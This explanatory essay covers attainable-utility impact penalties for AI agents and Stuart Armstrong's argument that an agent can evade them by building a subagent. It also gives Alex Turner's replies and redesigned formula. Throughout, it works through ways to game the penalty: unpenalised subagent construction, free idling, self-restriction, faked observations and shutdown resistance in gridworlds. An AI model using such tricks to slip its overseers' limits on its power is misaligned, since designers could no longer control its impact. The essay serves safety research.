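# Stuart Armstrong's subagent argument against attainable-utility impact penalties

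## How attainable-utility penalties are meant to limit an AI agent

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward to discourage it from making large changes to the world. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is an impact penalty that Alex Turner developed from 2018 onwards, as a graduate student at Oregon State University. It depends on how much the agent changes its own ability to achieve various goals, not directly on how much matter it moves or breaks. In February 2020 Stuart Armstrong, who had designed impact penalties himself at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that an agent could get around AUP by building a second agent. His argument depends on how the penalty is calculated, in particular whose ability it measures and which alternative course of events it uses for comparison.

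### The side-effect problem

In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function, which assigns a number to what the agent does in each situation, and the agent learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in the way. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because a detour takes time and knocking over the vase doesn't reduce the reward.

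A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but that penalty won't protect the lamp or the rug. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) argues more generally that designers cannot feasibly foresee every side effect and write it into the model. To address this problem, Amodei and colleagues suggested a general penalty for changing the environment, which would push the robot towards less disruptive ways of doing the same job.

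Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) gave this idea a standard form in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Each turn, the agent receives its task reward minus β times the distance from the actual state of the world to a baseline state, where β sets how heavily impact counts. They preferred a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes, and a large enough reward should be able to outweigh the penalty for making them.

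Limiting side effects might also help prevent AI catastrophes. In an interview with the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna described many feared catastrophes as side effects, such as a system converting the Earth into paperclips in pursuit of its goal of making paperclips. Human values are hard to specify in full, and she hoped that "low impact" might be easier to specify.

### Rewards, discounting and Q-values

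AUP measures ability with a standard tool of reinforcement learning, the Q-value. On each turn, the agent is in some state and takes an action. A policy is a rule for choosing the action in every state. Later rewards count for less, so a reward that arrives k turns from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 five turns away is worth 0.9^5, or about 0.59.

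The optimal policy for a reward function R is the one with the highest expected total discounted reward. The Q-value Q_R(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the optimal policy for R from the next turn on.

The second half of that definition is hypothetical. The Q-value measures how well the agent could do if it switched to pursuing R after this one action, even if it has no intention of doing so. Designers can therefore compute Q-values for rewards unrelated to the agent's task. Turner's "attainable utility" is this sort of quantity, the best expected score the agent could achieve for a given reward function.

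### The penalty, term by term

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, defined the penalty for taking action a in state s as

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_R |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)|

The sum runs over a set of auxiliary rewards, which serve only to measure what the agent could achieve. The symbol ∅ stands for the no-op, which means doing nothing for one turn. For each auxiliary reward, the formula takes the absolute difference between what the agent could expect to achieve after the action and what it could expect to achieve after the no-op.

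Suppose that γ = 0.9 and the robot is just in front of the vase. One auxiliary reward function gives a single reward of 1 when the robot puts the vase on a shelf. The other gives a single reward of 1 when the robot reaches the far wall, where the box also has to go. If the robot idles for a turn, it could shelve the vase five turns from now or reach the wall six turns from now. Walking straight on breaks the vase but lets the robot reach the wall one turn sooner than idling would. Stepping around the vase means the robot could shelve it one turn later than after idling, and could still reach the wall six turns from now.

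| Action | Q for shelving the vase | Q for reaching the wall | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (∅) | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Walk straight on | 0 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Step around | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Nearly all of the 0.65 penalty comes from the lost vase. The remaining 0.06 comes from an improvement, the shorter distance to the wall.

To turn the penalty into something the agent optimises, Turner and his co-authors divided it by a scale and subtracted it from the primary reward R0, the reward for the actual task:

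R_AUP(s, a) = R0(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

One choice for SCALE is the sum of the auxiliary Q-values after doing nothing, here 0.59 + 0.53 = 1.12. Dividing by SCALE keeps the penalty from depending on whether the auxiliary rewards are written in ones or in thousands. The weight λ loosely reflects how much the designers distrust their own task reward. At λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the weighted penalty is about 0.39 for walking through the vase and about 0.04 for stepping around it. If delivering the box earns a reward of 1 and the detour delays delivery by a turn, the robot loses only 0.06 from the delay, so it goes around.

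The example is easier than the usual case because its first auxiliary reward mentions the vase. Turner and colleagues mostly drew their auxiliary rewards at random and did not assume that these included the reward the designers should have written. They expected an agent's abilities to pursue different goals to rise and fall together. A robot that gets stuck or destroyed becomes worse at almost everything, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, once someone identifies it.

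The penalty applies when an agent becomes more capable, as well as when it becomes less capable, to discourage it from avoiding correction. Suppose the designers are about to switch off a faulty robot, and it could hide in the factory. Hiding would leave it better able to achieve nearly every auxiliary reward than being off would, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding. Because the formula uses an absolute value, it penalizes the gain too.

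### Why measure ability

The amount of physical change an action causes is a poor guide to how much it matters. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) relay an argument about an AI that has pushed the Earth very slightly off balance. Over a billion years, this will shift the orbits of the planets. Killing every human would be a trivial change by comparison, if change is measured by displaced mass. A designer could tell the AI which changes count, but that would require the list of human concerns that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

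Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, looked instead at why an agent would do serious harm. In a later review of his 2018 post on AUP, he argued that an agent whose goal is not itself "evil" has a reason to hurt people only to become better able to get what it wants. Money, computing power and freedom from shutdown help with almost any goal, and an agent that gathers enough of them leaves less for everyone else. An agent that gains no power should then have little ability or motive to cause a catastrophe. Making one paperclip barely changes what the agent could do next, whereas taking over the planet's factories changes it greatly.

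Turner called the underlying claim the catastrophic convergence conjecture. It holds that if an agent's goal does not match what people want, the best policy for reaching that goal will tend to cause a catastrophe, because gaining power helps the agent reach it. By a catastrophe he meant, roughly, an event that destroys many agents' ability to get what they want. He allowed for exceptions, including harmless goals, such as a reward that an agent maximises by doing nothing, and malicious goals that lead to disaster without power-seeking. He also set aside harms that arise when many parties deploy such systems at once. He and others later proved theorems about when optimal agents seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much those theorems imply about existential risk.

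Even if the conjecture is true, it supports penalizing power, and the formula is only one attempt to measure power. Its Q-values measure what the robot can achieve, though the robot's owners are the ones who lose the vase. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP (2021), raised this, Turner agreed that convenience was a big part of the reason for using the robot's Q-values, since designers know which actions a robot can take but nobody has a good way to list those open to a human. As a partial justification, he said that people's losses are limited if they can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing after correction. He conceded that a robot's abilities do not always track human interests.

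*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes an assistant that steadily reduces a bystander's influence over events while every state of the world remains reachable by some route, so measures based on reachability would show no change.

### Two baselines

Any measure of change needs a baseline. The starting state is a poor one because the world changes even without the agent's help. In an example from Krakovna and her co-authors, a dish travels along a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt to a hungry customer. An agent penalised for every departure from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Researchers therefore usually compare the actual world with one in which the agent does nothing, though "does nothing" can mean two things. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still summarises the side-effects literature in terms of this comparison.

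The penalty compares the current state with a baseline state. The inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing since the start, while the stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if it had done nothing on its last turn only.

A second vase example shows how the baselines differ. A vase on a conveyor belt is about to fall off the end and break, and a robot earns a reward for lifting it off. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world where the robot never acted, in which the vase breaks. The robot is therefore penalized on every turn that the vase stays whole, so its best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Researchers call this offsetting.

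The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot once, on the turn when it rescues the vase. After that, the vase is safe whether or not the robot does anything, so leaving it alone adds no penalty.

The AUP formula has the stepwise baseline built in, since both of its Q-values start from the current state s. Filan raised a problem with this baseline to Turner, using the example of a robot that opens a door on a windy day. Once the door is open, the wind will wreck the room if the robot does nothing, so closing the door counts as a change from the baseline and the robot is penalized for it. The owner would want the robot to offset its earlier action in this case. Turner said he did not know of a clean way to avoid this result while keeping the benefits of the stepwise baseline.

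The penalty can also understate delayed effects. Turner and his co-authors describe an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two turns. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for each turn the agent stays on. By their calculation, disabling the switch on the first turn incurs a penalty of just 1, because after one idle turn the optimal policy for that reward would disable it anyway. A comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their γ of 0.996. Their remedy, the inaction rollout, models several further turns of doing nothing after both the action and the no-op, then compares the agent's abilities at the two end points.

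### Why doing nothing is free

Substituting ∅ for a in the formula turns every term into |Q_R(s, ∅) − Q_R(s, ∅)|, which is zero, so the sum is also zero. This holds for any choice of auxiliary rewards and any value of γ. It also holds with rollouts, because the two modelled futures are then identical.

Turner and his co-authors counted this as an advantage of the stepwise baseline. It is an advantage for a robot alone in a room, because the robot always has an option that carries no penalty and is never penalized for events it did not cause. The inaction baseline does not guarantee this, and the robot that rescued the vase was penalized on every turn it did nothing.

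The penalty is zero on any turn when the agent does nothing, regardless of what it did earlier. This is true even if it has already built a second machine that makes its own plans.

### Relative reachability and twenty billion questions

Armstrong compared AUP with two other penalties. One is relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, which scores each state of the world by how quickly the agent could reach it. A state N turns away scores γ^N. The penalty is the average drop in these scores compared with the baseline, ignoring increases. This is close to a special case of attainable utility that has one auxiliary reward for reaching each state and penalizes only losses.

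The other was Armstrong's own. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, among them the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, under the heading "twenty billion questions". The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values:

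max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Here V_w is the list of values in world w, X means that the AI was turned on, and ¬X means that it never was. The hope was that no agent could become very powerful without disturbing some of the variables.

This penalty contains no term for what any particular agent could do. If the Shanghai index moves because of the AI, the penalty counts the change, whether the AI traded the shares or built something else to trade them. Relative reachability and AUP both depend on the options of one named agent. Armstrong nevertheless called Turner's attainable-utility approach "more promising" in the post where he showed how to get around it. He wrote in 2020 that his own measures had worked only in narrow circumstances and needed tricks to produce anything useful.

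## Armstrong's argument: worked examples and general proof

Armstrong's argument in *Subagents and impact measures*, a sequence of online posts he mostly wrote in February 2020, relies on the rule that doing nothing incurs no penalty. Suppose an agent A can build a second machine, the subagent SA, without incurring a penalty. Under the stepwise baseline, A can then do nothing forever without penalty while SA does the job, using means that would have incurred a penalty if A had used them. The argument therefore depends on the penalty A incurs for building SA and on what SA may do afterwards.

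### The teleporter world

The first example, in *Appendix*, has a robot, A, on a grid of squares. A earns a primary reward R0 of 1 when a robot presses a blue button at the far end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor hold teleporters, and a robot that steps into one can jump to any square from then on. Teleporting stands for becoming very powerful. To discourage it, the designers use one auxiliary reward, which A would get for standing on a red button that it can reach only by teleporting.

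Suppose the red-button reward is 100, γ is 0.9, and A is two moves from the nearest teleporter. A could be on the red button in three turns, two to reach the teleporter and one to jump, so its attainable utility is 100 × 0.9^3, or 72.9. If A steps away from the teleporter, this falls to 65.61, a penalty of 7.29. If A steps closer, it rises to 81, a penalty of 8.1. Both penalties exceed the task's maximum value of 1, so A does neither. It zigzags down the corridor, always exactly two moves from some teleporter, and reaches the blue button without gaining any power, so the penalty has worked as intended so far.

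Now suppose there are robot parts within A's reach. A stays two moves from a teleporter while it assembles SA, and its quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter without SA's help. Its attainable utility stays at 72.9 throughout, so building SA incurs no penalty. A then does nothing for ever, while SA takes three turns to walk to the teleporter and jump to the blue button. The plan is worthwhile if assembly plus those three turns takes less time than A's own walk to the blue button.

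Armstrong also had a fallback in case A could not stand still. SA could promise to teleport to the red button two turns after A asks, and then take A apart. A never asks, but the formula still counts A as having the ability because A could ask.

### A general construction

The teleporter world has only one auxiliary reward, and a second robot is no help in earning it. In *In theory*, Armstrong gave a construction for any set of auxiliary rewards. He let A build SA in a single action, to separate the cost of having a subagent from the cost of making one. He then made four assumptions:

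- A can make its policy visible to SA, so SA can tell if A starts to pursue an auxiliary reward.
- SA can dismantle itself, which returns the world to the state it would have been in without SA.
- SA has a policy that produces no more of any auxiliary reward R than A could get by idling for one turn and then pursuing R itself. Ideally this policy is also good for R0.
- On its first turn, SA must follow a fixed rule. If A has switched to the best policy for an auxiliary reward, SA dismantles itself. Otherwise it follows the policy in the third assumption.

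The Q-value Q_R(s, build) is what A could expect to get for R if it built SA and then pursued R optimally. But if A did pursue R, SA would dismantle itself, and A would be where it would have been after a turn of doing nothing. So for every auxiliary reward,

Q_R(s, build) = Q_R(s, ∅)

and the penalty for building SA is zero. In reality A never pursues R. It does nothing from then on, which is also free, and SA gets on with R0.

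The third assumption rules out an SA that is too useful. If SA would press the red button in its normal work sooner than A could, A's best plan for the red-button reward would be to leave SA running. Q_R(s, build) would then exceed Q_R(s, ∅), and A would be penalized for the difference. A reader of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the post in which Armstrong brought the argument together, drew a method from this, which is to build a subagent slightly worse than A at the auxiliary goal and release it. The assumption limits what SA achieves for the auxiliary rewards, but SA may be able to achieve far more.

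Dismantling is the simplest way to satisfy the equation, but SA could instead help or hinder A just enough to leave A's expected score unchanged. SA would need to do this only for the one reward that A was pursuing.

### Do rollouts close the gap?

A commenter on *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* objected that the plain stepwise baseline misses all delayed effects, with or without subagents. Inaction rollouts are supposed to catch them. SA would keep acting during the modelled idle turns, so if it achieved an auxiliary reward, A would be penalized for having built it. In the commenter's view, building SA goes unpenalized in the teleporter world only because the auxiliary reward requires A itself to be on the red button and SA never goes there. Designers could choose a more sensitive reward, such as one for reaching any state other than the starting state. The world stays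 in the starting state if A idles alone, but a working SA soon changes it.

Armstrong replied that this would require a general way to identify subagents, which he thought impossible. The commenter answered that designers only need to recognise the starting state, which seems right. Armstrong's stronger reply was that the penalty deters A from building SA only if it is larger for building SA than for the other useful things A could do. Designers want A to do something, so they will set the penalty low enough to allow some impact, and once A has built SA, A incurs no further penalty.

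The commenter agreed that the comparison matters and gave a case where it could favour SA. If an agent driving a car on a winding road did nothing, the model predicts that the car would crash, so rollouts can penalise the agent every time it turns the wheel. An agent that builds a subagent to drive avoids those repeated penalties.

Rollouts do restrain SA, though. After building SA, A actually does nothing, so the future modelled for an idle A is the one that happens. Armstrong accepted that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when A builds SA. In the teleporter world, SA could still gain the ability to teleport but could not press the red button.

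In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong looked for a way to free SA from this limit too. A could use a slight variant of doing nothing, at a tiny penalty, to signal that it was not in the modelled future. SA could then drop nearly all its restrictions. A commenter doubted that SA could keep A's attainable utilities at their baseline values for every auxiliary reward and every rollout length unless SA did nothing. Armstrong answered that this depends on how early SA can detect which reward A is pursuing, because SA must keep the power to control many rewards until then. Without a signal from A, SA is never completely free under inaction rollouts.

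### The corridor world

Under the inaction baseline, A can't reset the comparison by standing still. Armstrong tested this baseline on a second grid. A starts eight moves from a red button, and the auxiliary reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on that button. R0 is 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button to the east. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red button, and a long, winding corridor stays away from it.

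Armstrong first considered a penalty only on gains in power. V_A is A's attainable utility for the red button. If A does nothing, it stays eight moves away, so with γ = 0.9 the baseline value is 0.9^8, or 0.43. The penalty is max(0, V_A − 0.43), which is positive on any square less than eight moves from the red button. If the penalty has a large weight, A follows the winding corridor. This takes 28 turns, so R0 is worth only 0.9^28, or 0.05.

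SA can take the short corridor in nine turns. If A spends five turns building SA, R0 is worth 0.9^14, or about 0.23. Building SA remains the better choice as long as it takes A fewer than 19 turns.

On the way, SA passes one move from the red button. If SA were pursuing the auxiliary reward, its attainable utility there would be 0.9. But the penalty depends on A's attainable utility, and A is still eight moves away. If A could shout "go south!" and SA would obey, V_A would jump to 0.9 and A would be penalized, so A has to give up some control over SA to escape the penalty.

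An obvious fix is to count SA's abilities as well as A's. Armstrong objected that designers would first have to define a subagent, and that SA might not have a recognisable policy. For example, A could send a boulder rolling down the corridor to the blue button. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn south, because its momentum determines its path, just as a hardwired program determines SA's.

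The one restriction left on SA is that it must not press the red button, whereas A must avoid being able to press it too soon. Suppose the button lies across the short corridor, so that SA would have to step on it. A's best plan for the auxiliary reward would then be to stand and wait, so V_A would climb towards 1 as SA approached, and A would be penalised for the rise.

In another variant, a robot triggers the auxiliary reward only by spending an odd number of turns on the red button. SA can cross the button without triggering the reward by pausing there for one extra turn. This doesn't work for A, because V_A measures what A would get if it were trying to earn the reward. V_A therefore rises as A approaches the button, even if A plans to pause.

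### Gained power and lost power

These examples follow from a general inequality. V_A is the most that A could achieve for an auxiliary reward while SA follows its program. Let V_pair be the most that A and SA could achieve if both pursued that reward. The pair could always choose to leave SA's program alone, so

V_pair ≥ V_A

Let B be the baseline value. A penalty on lost power is max(0, B − V), which shrinks as V grows. The pair's loss is therefore never larger than A's, so a penalty that stops A from becoming weaker than the baseline also stops the pair.

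A penalty on gained power, max(0, V − B), grows with V, so the pair's gain can be much larger than A's. When SA is next to the red button in the corridor world, A's gain is zero but the pair's gain is 0.9 − 0.43, or 0.47. However, the auxiliary reward that A and SA actually obtain can't exceed V_A, because V_A is the result of A's best policy. Keeping V_A down to B therefore limits the reward they actually obtain to B, but not the reward they could obtain if they tried.

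Armstrong illustrated the penalty on lost power with a grid where A starts 15 moves from the red button and has to give its own legs to SA. If SA were independent, A could no longer reach the button, so V_A would fall from 0.9^15, or about 0.21, to zero. SA could press the button on A's behalf, but the reward is given only once, so V_A would be zero after that. An SA that obeys A's orders avoids this loss of power, because A could still have the button pressed.

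To satisfy AUP, which penalises gains and losses alike, A needs some control over SA, but not too much. In Armstrong's solution for a start eight moves from the red button, only SA has legs, and it stays within eight moves of the button. If A orders SA to press the button, SA takes exactly eight turns to get there. V_A therefore always equals its baseline value, even if SA could have got there sooner. Armstrong compared this to spending his cash but keeping a bank card, so he has little money on him but can always get more.

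For the general case, Armstrong assumed that SA could raise A's expected score for each auxiliary reward above the baseline or push it below. Some policy in between would then match the baseline exactly. If SA could not match the baseline, it would only have to keep the average penalty lower than A's other options would.

Armstrong called AUP and relative reachability "indexical" because both depend on one agent's options. His own twenty billion questions is not indexical. His verdicts were:

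| Penalty | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Fails | Holds |
| Relative reachability | Fails | Holds |
| AUP | Fails | Mostly fails |

The results in the stepwise column follow from the zero penalty for doing nothing, and they assume a world without randomness. In the other column, relative reachability holds because it penalises only losses. AUP's limit on losses also holds, but AUP was meant to stop an agent from gaining power, and Armstrong concluded that a subagent mostly defeats that purpose.

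### Self-restriction without a subagent

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong argued that subagents are only one case of a wider problem. The impact penalty depends on what A could do in future, so A can reduce it by restricting its own future actions. In the corridor world, if A can make itself unable to turn while walking, it can go down the short corridor past the red button without any rise in V_A, because it can no longer turn to press the button. This turns a restriction on what A is able to do into a restriction on what it does.

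Armstrong described an "ultimate" subagent, SA, that has A boxed inside it. SA promises to obey A in circumstances that will never arise, and A never gives an order. The result is in effect the original agent with a weaker penalty. Two later posts in his sequence examine the related problem of time-inconsistency, where an agent has a reason to bind its future self.

### Objections to the construction

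SA is programmed to react if A follows the best policy for an auxiliary reward, but A's best policy depends on how SA will react. A reader pointed out this circularity and asked for proof that a non-circular version exists. Armstrong replied that A wrote SA's program and can predict SA's reactions, and that A could let SA read A's mind. The reader objected that mind-reading breaks the formal separation between an agent and its environment.

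Armstrong then offered a simpler rule, under which SA gets out of the way if A starts moving. This removes the circularity in the corridor world, because SA no longer has to work out what is optimal. The rule would not work for every auxiliary reward, though, because if the best policy for some reward begins with waiting, SA could not distinguish that waiting from A's usual inaction.

In a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Flo questioned how free SA would be, since having to cancel out any change in A's attainable utilities might constrain it heavily. Weakening A, for instance, should bring a large penalty unless SA could reverse it. In the comments on *Appendix*, Armstrong replied that SA has the same goal as A, R0 minus the penalty, but that the penalty refers only to A. SA can therefore gather power for itself and strengthen or weaken A as needed to keep the penalty low. He later added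 that SA might need no restriction after its first action. This answers Flo's objection for the plain stepwise baseline. Under the inaction baseline, SA has to keep balancing A's attainable utilities, and Armstrong acknowledged that a large set of auxiliary rewards would impose many constraints.

Flo also suggested that much of A's attainable utility might come from its ability to build machines. If A could build a specialised machine for any one auxiliary reward, but had time or materials for only a few machines, building a general-purpose SA would reduce how much of every auxiliary reward it could attain. Armstrong replied that one subagent is enough, since it can build others, but this does not address the loss from building the first. An SA could avoid that loss by dismantling itself and returning its parts, but only if it could do so instantly.

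Armstrong thought his argument was most open to criticism on whether A could avoid a penalty at every step of building SA. The general proof does not settle this, because it assumes that A can build SA in one action. If A could still reprogram the nearly finished robot, it could make the robot press the red button, so V_A might rise before SA was complete. Armstrong's solution was to decide on SA's program first, hardwire it as early as possible and attach the legs last. He also noted other complications, such as the resources that SA's parts use up and the chance that SA blocks A's path.

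Outside his examples, Armstrong argued first that nobody had proved it impossible to build SA without penalty, so a superintelligent agent should usually find a way. This is weak, because the lack of such a proof does not show that a way exists. He also argued that building SA only has to incur a smaller penalty than A's other ways of getting useful work done. This is more persuasive, since almost any useful action is likely to incur some penalty. But it depends on how large the penalty for the building steps would be with many auxiliary rewards, which Armstrong did not estimate.

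## Turner's replies and his redesigned penalty

Armstrong first raised the subagent problem with Turner in 2018, more than a year before he wrote his sequence. Turner had introduced AUP that year in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, where he claimed that creating a high-impact successor is "basically just as impactful as being that successor agent". Armstrong disputed this in the comments.

### The 2018 exchange

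The 2018 penalty measured how much each action changed the agent's ability to score well on each computable utility function, with more weight on simpler functions. These functions score whole histories of the agent's actions and observations from 0 to 1.

Armstrong proposed an action that releases SA to kill all humans and replace them with robots that behave as the humans would have. SA would pursue A's goal while keeping A's penalty as small as possible. A would have no control over SA, so SA's power would not count as A's.

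Turner answered that such a successor must either raise or lower A's attainable utilities, and that the penalty counts changes in both directions. If A can't take control of SA, a powerful machine is in its way and A becomes worse at achieving other goals. If A can take control, it becomes better at them. This reply doesn't cover an SA that helps A exactly as much as it hinders A, which is the case Armstrong used in his general construction in 2020.

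On 25 September 2018 Armstrong published a more formal version of the argument. He compared two actions that A could take on its first turn, one that releases SA and one that has no effect, and assumed that A would observe the same things afterwards either way. The two histories then differ only in the name of the first action. For every utility function that assigns a higher value to one name, there is an almost equally simple function that does the reverse, so the two actions incur nearly the same penalty. Armstrong thought the obvious remedy was to choose utility functions that measure the state of the world, which would turn AUP into a version of his own twenty billion questions.

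### Intent verification

Turner recognised this plan, which his post already listed as "observational wireheading". In it, a device detects which utility function the agent is maximising and shows the agent observations that keep its attainable utility unchanged. The post listed other ways to game the penalty, such as delaying an impact until after the period the penalty covers. Turner answered all of them with a rule he called intent verification.

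The rule imposes a penalty of 1.01 on any action that does not leave the agent better able to achieve its own goal than doing nothing would. No outcome is worth more than 1, so the agent never takes such an action. Turner reasoned that an agent that is only making paperclips has no use for a device that fakes its observations. He expected at least one step in any trick to incur the penalty if designers divide plans into small enough steps.

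Armstrong replied that the rule can't distinguish a trick from ordinary restraint. Suppose a machine asks A to confirm that A wants only one paperclip. A low-impact agent should confirm, but confirming is a bad choice for an agent that wants more paperclips. Any modest plan contains steps like this if it is divided finely enough. Turner responded that an action can be worse than the best one and still better than doing nothing, but he left open how often this would be true.

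Another commenter pointed out that the rule could make an agent procrastinate. If A can start its plan later and do just as well, starting now doesn't improve its prospects, so A has to wait until the last possible moment. Turner agreed that this would happen in fully predictable worlds.

Turner did not keep the rule, which appears in neither the 2019 formula nor the equations he published in 2020. His 2020 penalty does almost the opposite by penalising an agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal.

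### A fault in the design?

Turner welcomed Armstrong's teleporter example in 2020. He agreed that an agent can act so that the formal measure of its power no longer matches its real power, and he called this the main open challenge in impact measurement. But he compared it to what he called the easy problem of wireheading, in which an agent that maximises a reward signal has a reason to tamper with the sensor. Designers can keep blocking individual kinds of tampering, but the better fix is to have the agent judge future outcomes by its current goal. Turner hoped a better design would solve the subagent problem too. Unlike human values, the agent's goal is already written down in full, so measuring its ability to achieve that goal should be possible.

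Armstrong had also said that a set of auxiliary rewards rich enough to catch SA would resemble twenty billion questions and probably stop the agent from doing anything. Turner replied that a set can be very rich without resembling that list, for example if it contains every linear function of the agent's camera pixels.

### Using the agent's own reward

Turner published his redesign on 27 February 2020. He started from a version of AUP with a single auxiliary reward for survival, which is 1 on every turn the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. This is a reasonable proxy for power, but he accepted that a very capable agent could game it. As in Armstrong's general construction, the agent could build a machine that keeps the agent's measured ability to survive constant while the agent becomes far better at its own task.

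Turner's fix was to use the agent's own reward, R0, as the auxiliary reward. According to the catastrophic convergence conjecture, agents cause catastrophes because they gather power to achieve their own goals, so he wanted to limit their ability to do so. The penalty now applies when an agent becomes better able to achieve R0, so the trick with the survival reward no longer works. He had already suggested this in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, where he called the idea elegant.

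The agent actually maximises R0 minus the penalty, so Turner considered whether it could become better at that while appearing no better at R0. Let V_R0(s) be the most R0 that the agent could expect from state s, and V_AUP(s) the most it could expect after penalties. Penalties only subtract, so

V_R0(s) ≥ V_AUP(s)

Keeping V_R0 low therefore keeps V_AUP low. Turner concluded that A would have no reason to build an SA that removed the penalty by holding A back, because that SA would also ruin A's prospects for R0.

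Armstrong replied that this was incorrect, because the penalty compares A's actions only with A's inaction. SA has to cripple A so that nothing A does makes a difference, and then maximise R0 itself. V_R0 stays high because SA will earn the reward, but it is the same whether A acts or idles, so the penalty is zero. Armstrong's reply seems right, because the inequality is useful only if something keeps V_R0 low, and comparing an action with one idle turn can't do that once SA is running.

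### The route to equation 5

Using R0 to measure power caused new problems, which Turner addressed with three more changes.

A Q-value includes the reward for the current action, so the agent would be penalized for all the extra R0 it earned. Turner removed this immediate reward and compared only the reward the agent could expect from the next turn on. Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to pursue as much reward as it can in a single turn.

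Turner also changed the penalty's scale. Dividing by Q(s, ∅) had made the penalty smaller as the agent grew more powerful, even though he thought the last gains in ability were the most dangerous. An agent might raise its attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9 by being useful and taking basic security precautions, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power from people. He therefore divided by V(s) − Q(s, ∅), the amount the agent loses by idling for one turn, and required the agent to idle when that amount is zero.

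Lastly, he dropped the penalty on losses. An agent that follows a modest plan passes up better opportunities to earn R0, and designers don't want to discourage that. The result was his equation 5, whose penalty term is

λ · max(E[V(s_a)] − E[V(s_∅)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

Every V and Q here refers to R0. The next state is s_a if the agent takes action a and s_∅ if it idles, and E is expected value.

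Suppose that γ = 0.9 and a paperclip-making agent has three options, none of which gives immediate reward. On the next turn, V would be 0.90 if the agent seized a network of factories, 0.52 if it fetched more wire, and 0.50 if it idled. Then V(s) is 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 and Q(s, ∅) is 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45, so the denominator is 0.36. The penalty is (0.40/0.36)λ ≈ 1.11λ for seizing the factories and (0.02/0.36)λ ≈ 0.06λ for fetching wire.

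Turner wanted a gap of this kind. Designers could start with a λ so large that the agent does nothing, then slowly lower it until the agent does something useful. If catastrophic plans always incur, say, ten times the penalty of reasonable ones, the agent will carry out a reasonable plan first.

But the gap depends on what else the agent could do. Suppose a robot is five turns from delivering a box and has no factories to seize. A step forward raises V on the next turn from 0.590 to 0.656, while idling would lose 0.590 − 0.531 = 0.059 in value. The penalty for the step is λ × 0.066/0.059, which is again 1.11λ. The formula measures how close an action comes to the best one available, so an ordinary step towards the goal can incur as large a penalty as a takeover.

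A commenter saw another weakness in the denominator. Moderately good actions incur little penalty when an extremely good one is available, so an agent might make one available and then gain power through the moderately good actions. Turner answered that designers could limit this by bounding the reward and could partly test for it with experiments.

### The off-switch check

Turner checked equation 5 on the off-switch problem from *Conservative Agency*, a small gridworld where the agent has two turns to disable the switch. The original AUP agent disables the switch and finishes the level when λ is 1 or less. Its only sizeable penalty comes from finishing the level, which reduces its attainable auxiliary rewards to zero. This penalty is about λ, and the reward is 1.

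Under equation 5, the agent incurs a penalty for following the best route to the goal but not for finishing. It resists shutdown only when λ is 0.125 or less, so it accepts shutdown at many settings where the original agent did not.

The test can't show much more than that. The agent has to disable the switch to reach the goal, so an agent that avoids gaining power behaves just like one the penalty has made useless. The level also gives the agent no way to build SA. Turner called the test a sanity check and said it was still an open question whether equation 5 would produce the mild plans he wanted in richer environments.

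### Finishing SA on time or one turn late

In the same post, Turner included an argument that Armstrong had sent him privately. Armstrong pointed out that idling still incurs no penalty under equation 5, so A can avoid all further penalties once SA exists. He then described how A could build SA without a penalty, assuming that building it takes N turns and is close to the best plan for R0.

A writes SA's program first. If SA is finished in N turns, SA restrains A for one turn and then maximises R0. If SA is finished in N + 1 turns, it starts maximising R0 at once. Suppose N is 5 and SA needs three turns to earn a reward of 1. If A builds without a break, the reward arrives after 5 + 1 + 3 = 9 turns. If A pauses once, it arrives after 6 + 3 = 9 turns. With γ = 0.9, the reward is worth 0.39 either way, so continuing to build gives A no advantage over pausing, and the numerator in equation 5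 is zero. A loses only one turn, since an unrestricted SA would have earned the reward after eight turns.

Using R0 as the auxiliary reward doesn't prevent this, because the trick depends on how the penalty measures inaction. Turner's rule for a zero denominator might sometimes prevent it. If building SA is exactly the best plan, pausing is equally good and the rule makes A do nothing. Armstrong assumed only that building SA is close to the best plan, so whether the rule applies depends on A's alternatives.

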